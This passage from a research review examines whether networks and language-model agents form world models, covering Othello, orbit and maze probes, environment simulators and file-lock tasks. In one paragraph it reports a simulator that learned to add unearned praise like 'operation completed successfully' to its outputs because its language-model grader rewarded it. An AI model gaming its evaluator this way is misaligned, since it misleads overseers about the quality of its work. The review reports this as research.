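where M is the mass of the sun. The last two positions are enough. Liu and colleagues trained networks that could use two positions or a hundred, then looked for linear encodings of force and of the orbit's ellipse:

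| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given a long history of past positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. It predicted more accurately than the network that encoded force, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

So "no world model" is a poor description of the network given a long history. For one planet around a sun of known mass, an ellipse and a place on it determine the planet's future motion just as well as a position and a velocity do. Newton's description is better for other questions, such as what force acts on the planet or how a second planet would pull on it.

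However, Liu and colleagues solve an easier problem than the original, because all their orbits have the same value of GM. If the sun's mass varied, as it did for Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not be enough to determine how strongly the sun pulls. The equation also shows that, for short steps, force is close to a linear combination of three successive positions, so a network that predicts the next position well from the last two will almost inevitably encode the force. Liu and colleagues did not edit the encoded force or repeat the inductive bias probe, so it remains unshown that the network would apply Newton's law to a new task. Their results do show that the earlier finding depended heavily on the format of the data and does not reflect a general limit of transformers.

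### Boards with the same legal moves

Fine-tuned networks that do not generalize by the true state may generalize by something coarser. Vafa and colleagues suspected that a network trained to predict the next move groups together states that have the same legal next moves, such as positions 2, 3 and 4 in the corridor. They took a network trained on Othello and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board, so the network had recovered enough of the board for its original task of predicting the next move.

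They then split the score for distinguishing state into two parts. An Othello transformer scored 0.63 on pairs of different boards with different legal moves, and 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. All five kinds of network they tested showed such a gap in Othello and in the corridor.

Two such boards can have different legal moves later in the game, so a network that merged them completely would soon make illegal moves, which these networks rarely do.

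Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two findings in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They found that linear probes were less accurate for squares that don't affect the next legal moves than for squares that do, but that the network still represented both. They distinguished three ways training can produce such a representation. The representation can help predict the next move directly. It can help with later moves, because the network uses its earlier activity. Or it can arise because the network applies the same weights at every step, so a computation useful at one point in the game also runs at others. For squares with no effect on the next move, the first route did not clearly contribute to the representation, but the other two did.

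The taxi network similarly represents intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions, but it still distinguishes them. Beckmann and colleagues found that this makes many errors harmless, since a move that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the real one. Similar representations could also explain some of the results of the inductive bias probe. After only 100 examples, a network may well give similar labels to states it represents similarly, even if it would separate them given more examples.

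### No model, a coarser model or one that fine-tuning misses?

These failures have more than one cause. The shortest-path taxi network comes closest to having no model, since it fails the behavioural tests and edits to its internal representation of position rarely work. The championship version of Othello-GPT also fails badly, although probes could read much of the board from its activity.

A coarser model explains part of the Othello evidence, but the difference is one of degree. It doesn't explain the low scores for *respecting* state, because a network that merged too many boards would still treat two histories of the same board alike. With 10 fine-tuning examples, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. More examples taught it to separate different boards, but also to separate histories that led to the same board,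 so the fine-tuned network was not generalizing from the board alone.

Learning to predict Othello moves had clearly taught the transformer something about the board that it could reuse. When Vafa and colleagues then trained it to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, while a transformer that started from scratch was right 75.4% of the time. On the inductive bias probe, however, the transformer with Othello training did no better than the one without it. That probe covered only the first ten moves of 210 openings, and fine-tuning on so few examples may have adjusted whichever features were easiest to use, without using the board representation. Vafa and colleagues make the good practical point that people adapt such networks to new tasks by fine-tuning, so a board model that fine-tuning doesn't use is of limited value, but the network may still contain one.

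Tests of a network's activity can also mislead by making the network look less capable than it is. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a network to predict a one-dimensional view of two moving discs. Probes could read the discs' positions, but edits based on those probes did not move the discs in the network's predictions. The researchers then trained a separate map from positions to network activity and used its output to overwrite one layer. After this edit, the network predicted the correct new view. The network seems to have worked by adjusting its recent views and refining a picture of the next one, without representing positions in the form the probes assumed. Brodjian and colleagues relate this to *causal states*, which group histories that give the same odds for everything that follows. Causal states extend the Myhill–Nerode idea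 to worlds that involve chance, and they need not match the variables a researcher would choose.

An internal test can find a correct state representation in a network that does not use it reliably. A network can also encode the state correctly and still fail a behavioural test because of errors that occur long after that step. Neither kind of test can replace the other, and researchers need to find the cause of a low score on either before concluding that the network has no model.

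Most of this evidence comes from networks that learned a single narrow task, and it may not apply to general language models. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current in 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values were. Most of the predictions of the force at the remaining points were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

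## Do language models that act as agents rely on a model of their environment?

Unlike the taxi network, which learned only from taxi routes, a language model learns from text about almost everything. As an agent, it may have to repair a program or fill in a form on a website, but it usually has no component dedicated to predicting what the program or website will do. If it keeps track of its environment anyway, it must have learned to do so from descriptions and practice. The early evidence comes from models that processed text without acting as agents.

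### Stories, places and dates

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave language models short accounts of events, such as someone pouring liquids from one beaker into another. They trained probes to read each object's resulting state from the models' activations. The probes did clearly better than chance but were far from perfect. When the researchers replaced a model's encoding of one beaker with an encoding from a different story, the model's continuation tended to fit the altered situation.

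Kenneth Li and colleagues use this result as their example of a local world model in their paper defining the term "world model". The models had extra training on these small worlds, and there is no evidence that the same representation explains what they do with other text.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied how Llama-2 models represent fixed facts. They gave the models place names, and linear probes could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures lived. This is background knowledge more than a representation of a changing state. An agent that books trains needs to know where Paris is, but it also needs to track which city the traveller is in now.

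### What word counts already contain

Suppose we count how often the names of American cities appear near the words "Atlantic" and "Pacific". Boston will mostly appear near the first and San Diego near the second, so a simple formula gives a rough longitude:

longitude ≈ a + b × (share of mentions near "Pacific")

Kenneth Li and colleagues point out that compressed tables of word co-occurrence counts, made without a neural network, already contain rough linear versions of many relationships, including the one between countries and their capitals. By their definition, a model has *learned* something only if no equally simple function can find it in the input. They conclude that more work is needed to show that the geography in language models meets this definition.

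A researcher could settle this by training the same kind of probe on word counts for the same places and crediting the language model only with the difference in accuracy. The researcher would first need to compress the word counts to about as many numbers per place as the model's activity has, because a linear probe can fit almost any set of coordinates when it has more numbers per place than there are places.

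The objection is weaker than it may seem, because a language model receives text, not a table of counts. The word "Paris" does not contain a latitude, so training must have stored that information in the weights. The comparison would show whether the model does more than summarize which words occur together. It would not show whether the model uses the coordinates, for example to say which of two cities is further north. Testing that requires an intervention.

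This objection applies less to stories because the order of events matters. "Ann put the key in the box, then in the drawer" and "Ann put the key in the drawer, then in the box" contain the same words, but the key ends up in different places.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", the line ended in "green". The earlier words in the line changed to suit the new ending.

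This is good evidence of looking ahead, because the model picked a later output first and then chose the words leading to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies in which language models did the same.

But the word "rabbit" is one of the model's own future actions. The only environment here is the page, and its transition rule is trivial, because each word the model writes is simply added to the text. In the terms of Baltieri and colleagues, the experiment found a model of the agent, not of its environment. The Sokoban agent's routes were also forecasts of its own actions, but they had to take walls and boxes into account. An agent that types a command to delete a file needs to know how file systems behave to foresee the result, since the file may be locked or missing,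 and the rhyming experiment doesn't test for that kind of knowledge.

### Language models trained to simulate

A language model becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a program that runs its commands and feeds the results back to it. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program the *harness*. The same kind of model can also learn to play the environment's part, taking in the history and the agent's latest action and predicting the response:

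ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀ … oₜ, a₀ … aₜ)

Here c is a description of the environment, and the hat marks a prediction. Qwen-AgentWorld, built by the Qwen Team, does this for seven kinds of environment: command lines, software projects, web searches, external tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. It represents screens as structured text, not images. The models first learned from recorded interactions, then learned to reason step by step about what would happen next, and finally received rewards for accurate predictions. In this last stage of training, they learned to add praise such as "operation completed successfully" to their predictions, because the language model that scored the predictions rewarded it. The developers had to add fixed checks that praise could not influence.

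To test the simulators, the developers took 2,170 steps from real interactions and had a language model compare each prediction with the real response. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 47.73 |
| The same after simulator training | 56.39 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 54.74 |
| The same after simulator training | 58.71 |
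| GPT-5.4, without simulator training | 58.25 |

In the last row, a general language model predicted these environments about as well as the best specialist, so ordinary training must already provide much of the necessary knowledge. This doesn't show that the model uses that knowledge when it acts, because here the instructions explicitly asked for a prediction. All the simulators did worst on web searches, where the best score was 37.82, presumably because the history contains little information about what a search engine will return.

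These models predict observations, which don't always reveal the environment's state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file changes a computer's state but may print nothing. A simulator can therefore predict the empty output correctly without having tracked the deletion. The error would show up a few steps later, if the simulator predicted that the agent could still open the file.

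### Two uses for the predictions

The first use is to have the simulator stand in for the real environment while a separate agent practises, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with their model in Doom. Qwen-AgentWorld does this with 4,000 simulated tasks in the style of OpenClaw, a platform for general digital assistants that the simulator had not been trained on. After practising on these tasks, an agent improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, it reached only 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

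In another experiment, agents learned to collect information from the web. One that practised with a live search engine scored 45.6% on a real test, while one that practised in the simulator scored 50.3%. Accurate prediction can't explain this advantage, because the developers had instructed the simulator to invent a fictional world and to leave complete answers out of its search results. The agent in the simulator therefore had to open the pages, and its page visits per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0, while the other agent's fell from 2.5 to 1.5. The simulator helped by providing well-designed exercises, much as extra noise had made Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom simulation better for training than a more faithful one. On a test of tool use, practice in the simulator without such instructions slightly lowered the agent's score, from 32.4 to 31.5, while practice with them raised it to 36.1.

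In the second use, the same network both predicts and acts. The developers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single responses and then, without further training, tested it as an agent. It improved on all seven benchmarks. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on command-line tasks, from 64.5% to 67.9% on software repairs, and from 62.3 to 71.3 on function calling, which its simulator training did not include.

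Its written reasoning suggests that better predictions were the reason. In steps where the model wrote down what it expected to happen, it was right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% after. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting a message. Before the training, the model predicted that a new routing rule would fix this, and it tried variations of the rule until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the recipient before consulting the routing rule, so it changed the list of recipients instead.

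This comes closer to showing that an agent uses a transition model, because the prediction appears before the action and the action fits it. However, nobody changed the predictions to see whether the actions would change. The training may also have improved the model's reasoning about computers in general, which would raise both numbers. Training a second copy for just as long on a different reasoning task would help separate the two explanations.

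### Prediction and action in the same weights

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, examined what happens inside a network that learns first to predict and then to act. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its success rates on tasks outside the training distribution were:

| Training | Success |
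|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| Acting only | 71.9% |
| Predicting the next observation word for word, then acting | 55.2% |
| Predicting the meaning of the next observation, then acting | 81.8% |

Prediction training therefore helped in only one form. With word-for-word prediction, the agent performed worse than with no prediction training, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned surface patterns of the text from this training.

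They then compared how learning to predict and learning to act had changed the network's weights. Each layer reads certain features from the network's activity and writes its results back in certain directions. The two changes read much the same features but wrote in almost unrelated directions. When the researchers removed the part of the change from learning to act that wrote in the 500 main directions of the change from learning to predict, the agent still succeeded 84.9% of the time. When they kept only that part, success fell to 56.8%.

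Learning to act was therefore more than a refinement of learning to predict, though both used similar information about the environment. We would expect this if the two abilities shared a representation of the environment's state. It isn't evidence that the agent predicts the result of an action before choosing it. Testing that would require disrupting the trained agent's predictions and observing whether its choices change.

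### Looking for the state inside an agent

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, as it moved through mazes of up to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole maze as text at every step. A probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of about 70% of the squares from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. On mazes where this probe reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%. The decoded maps were approximate, placing the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average and often missing walls.

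Since the maze is in the prompt, such a map may only be a partial copy of the input. The agent's mistakes are more informative. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze. But an imprecise map can make some wrong moves look correct by chance, and overall the agent's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

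Another decoder predicted the agent's next moves from the model's activity. Using activity from after the model had reasoned, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. For five moves in a row, the best result was 7.3%, using activity from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. These figures are weak evidence of a stored route, because a decoder could also beat guessing by using only the rough direction of the goal.

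The interventions mostly failed. The researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This affected the model's choice of move only when they did it in all layers at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing the activity for the maze text in every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different maze. Editing a single layer was not enough in Othello-GPT either, so the failure of the smaller edits doesn't prove that the model ignores its map.

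*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested language models on following spatial instructions given in text. Replacing the spatial state encoded in the middle layers did shift the answers towards the path that the new state implied. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on this task by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect. This evidence reaches the second rung of the ladder of claims, although the models were answering questions rather than acting step by step.

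Evidence for a transition model is weaker. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B records of what happened after somebody changed one variable in a small system, then asked it about the direct and delayed effects. A linear probe could read the answer from the last layer with 96% accuracy, or 85% when the variables had new names. When the length of the delay changed, accuracy fell to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the probe had not found a general representation of cause and delay.

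Other probes detect an agent's progress rather than the state of its environment. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, could tell from the internal activations of an agent based on Llama-2-7B whether a step was leading towards success. An agent could represent this without representing where anything is.

### A state that the agent knows and does not use

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure how far an agent's actions depart from the state it represents. They used the same 20-billion-parameter model in a maze with a key and a locked door, and recorded 3,194 decisions. Their measure is

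R = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

where both averages run over the states that a probe considers possible. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is on a square where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it is on a square where the values are reversed. Moving right is then worth 0.8 and moving up 0.2. If the agent moves up, R is 0.6.

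After the model had reasoned in writing, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, which means its actions were more consistent with the decoded state, even though its position was harder to decode. The probes placed the agent within one square of its true position 96% of the time before the reasoning and 61% after. Part of the gap may reflect poor estimates of what the agent prefers, because Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the agent's own choices, and those values predicted new choices only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after.

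In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction anyway. Across the decisions examined, the model changed its preferred action 682 times during reasoning, but at least one of its answers about the current state changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, set a task in which the agent cannot simply read the state from its latest observation. It has to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. From time to time, a message announces that the lock on some file has been switched, but not whether the file is now locked. If we write 1 for locked and −1 for unlocked, then after k switches

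lock now = (lock at the start) × (−1)ᵏ

The agents were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When they had to act without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 23% of its attempts to move or delete a file, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 15%. With reasoning, both broke it in less than 5% of attempts.

Probes of the models' activity recovered the locks' values about as well as a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the probes were 79% accurate and the classifier was 77% accurate. This comparison removes most of the evidence for an internal state representation, and the work on geography needs the same kind of control. After an odd number of switches, Qwen3-8B's direct answers tended to give the lock's old value.

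Even a correct state was not enough. Mouseli and Moayedi stopped the agents at 400 points each and varied what came immediately before the command:

| Text before the command | Rule-breaking attempts, Qwen3-8B | Rule-breaking attempts, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| A correct table of all the locks | 32% | 16% |
| The agent's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

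When the agents could see the table, they also attempted many more moves, so the total number of violations did not fall. Even with the state available, they often failed to connect it to the rule.

### The model on the page

A language-model agent can do part of its modelling in written reasoning, which researchers can edit directly without a probe. Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the agent's reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. When they kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision changed in at most two pairs.

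The action therefore depended far more on the written reasoning than on the events. But when the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the decision changed in just one pair. The agent seems to follow its conclusion about what to do, and the statements about the lock seem to matter because they lead it to that conclusion as it reasons.

Okcu and colleagues also found that added text strongly affected the agent's choices. When they added a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual action, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10% of cases. By contrast, adding a direction for a particular action to the model's activity produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. This failure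 is only weak evidence about world models, because the part of the network they changed encodes how firmly the agent has decided, not where it is in the maze.

The agents' sensitivity to added sentences also limits what can be concluded from the swapped reasoning. An agent that acts on any confident statement in its notes will follow a false model as readily as a true one. Events that make old notes wrong provide better evidence that reasoning serves as a state representation. When a new switch contradicted an earlier note, the agents responded little without fresh reasoning and clearly more with it. Even with fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file first, consistent with Brooks's advice to consult the world directly rather than an internal model.

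### Two positions

*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that language models should develop world models in their internal activity "and they do", citing Othello-GPT and Llama-2's representations of place and time. The Qwen Team also cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and argues that an agent able to predict feedback before acting can in principle do at least as well as one that can't.

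Beckmann and Queloz consider the opposing view "increasingly untenable". On that view, language models succeed by matching statistical patterns in text or, at most, by combining many heuristics based on shallow correlations. They would then resemble Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz trace the view to work by Emily Bender and others from 2020 and 2021. They expect heuristics and higher-level mechanisms to coexist in one model, so they would ask which of them handles a given task.

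That fits the results on agents better than either extreme. Counting words cannot explain why certain edits make an answer follow a new path, or how models make correct predictions about a mail server. But the evidence for the confident view comes mostly from models that were reading or playing a single game, and a representation of latitude in Llama-2 is not evidence that an agent uses a model of a file system before it types a command. The heuristic view accounts well for Qwen3-8B when it acts without reasoning, since it then relies on the last value it saw. The same network does much better when it reasons about the lock in writing, so whether it tracks the state depends on how it is used as well as on its training.

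These findings don't establish a limit for language models in general. The agents in these probing studies have between seven and twenty billion parameters, and the strongest current models are far more capable. The methods may not carry over easily either, since *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that realistic web tasks strain their assumptions. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) notes that most studies look for states or future behaviour, and that it is less clear whether language-model agents compare the later consequences of alternative actions. Researchers could test this directly in the file-lock task by editing the agent's internal encoding of a lock before it starts to reason, then checking whether its predictions about each possible command change and whether its choice changes with them.
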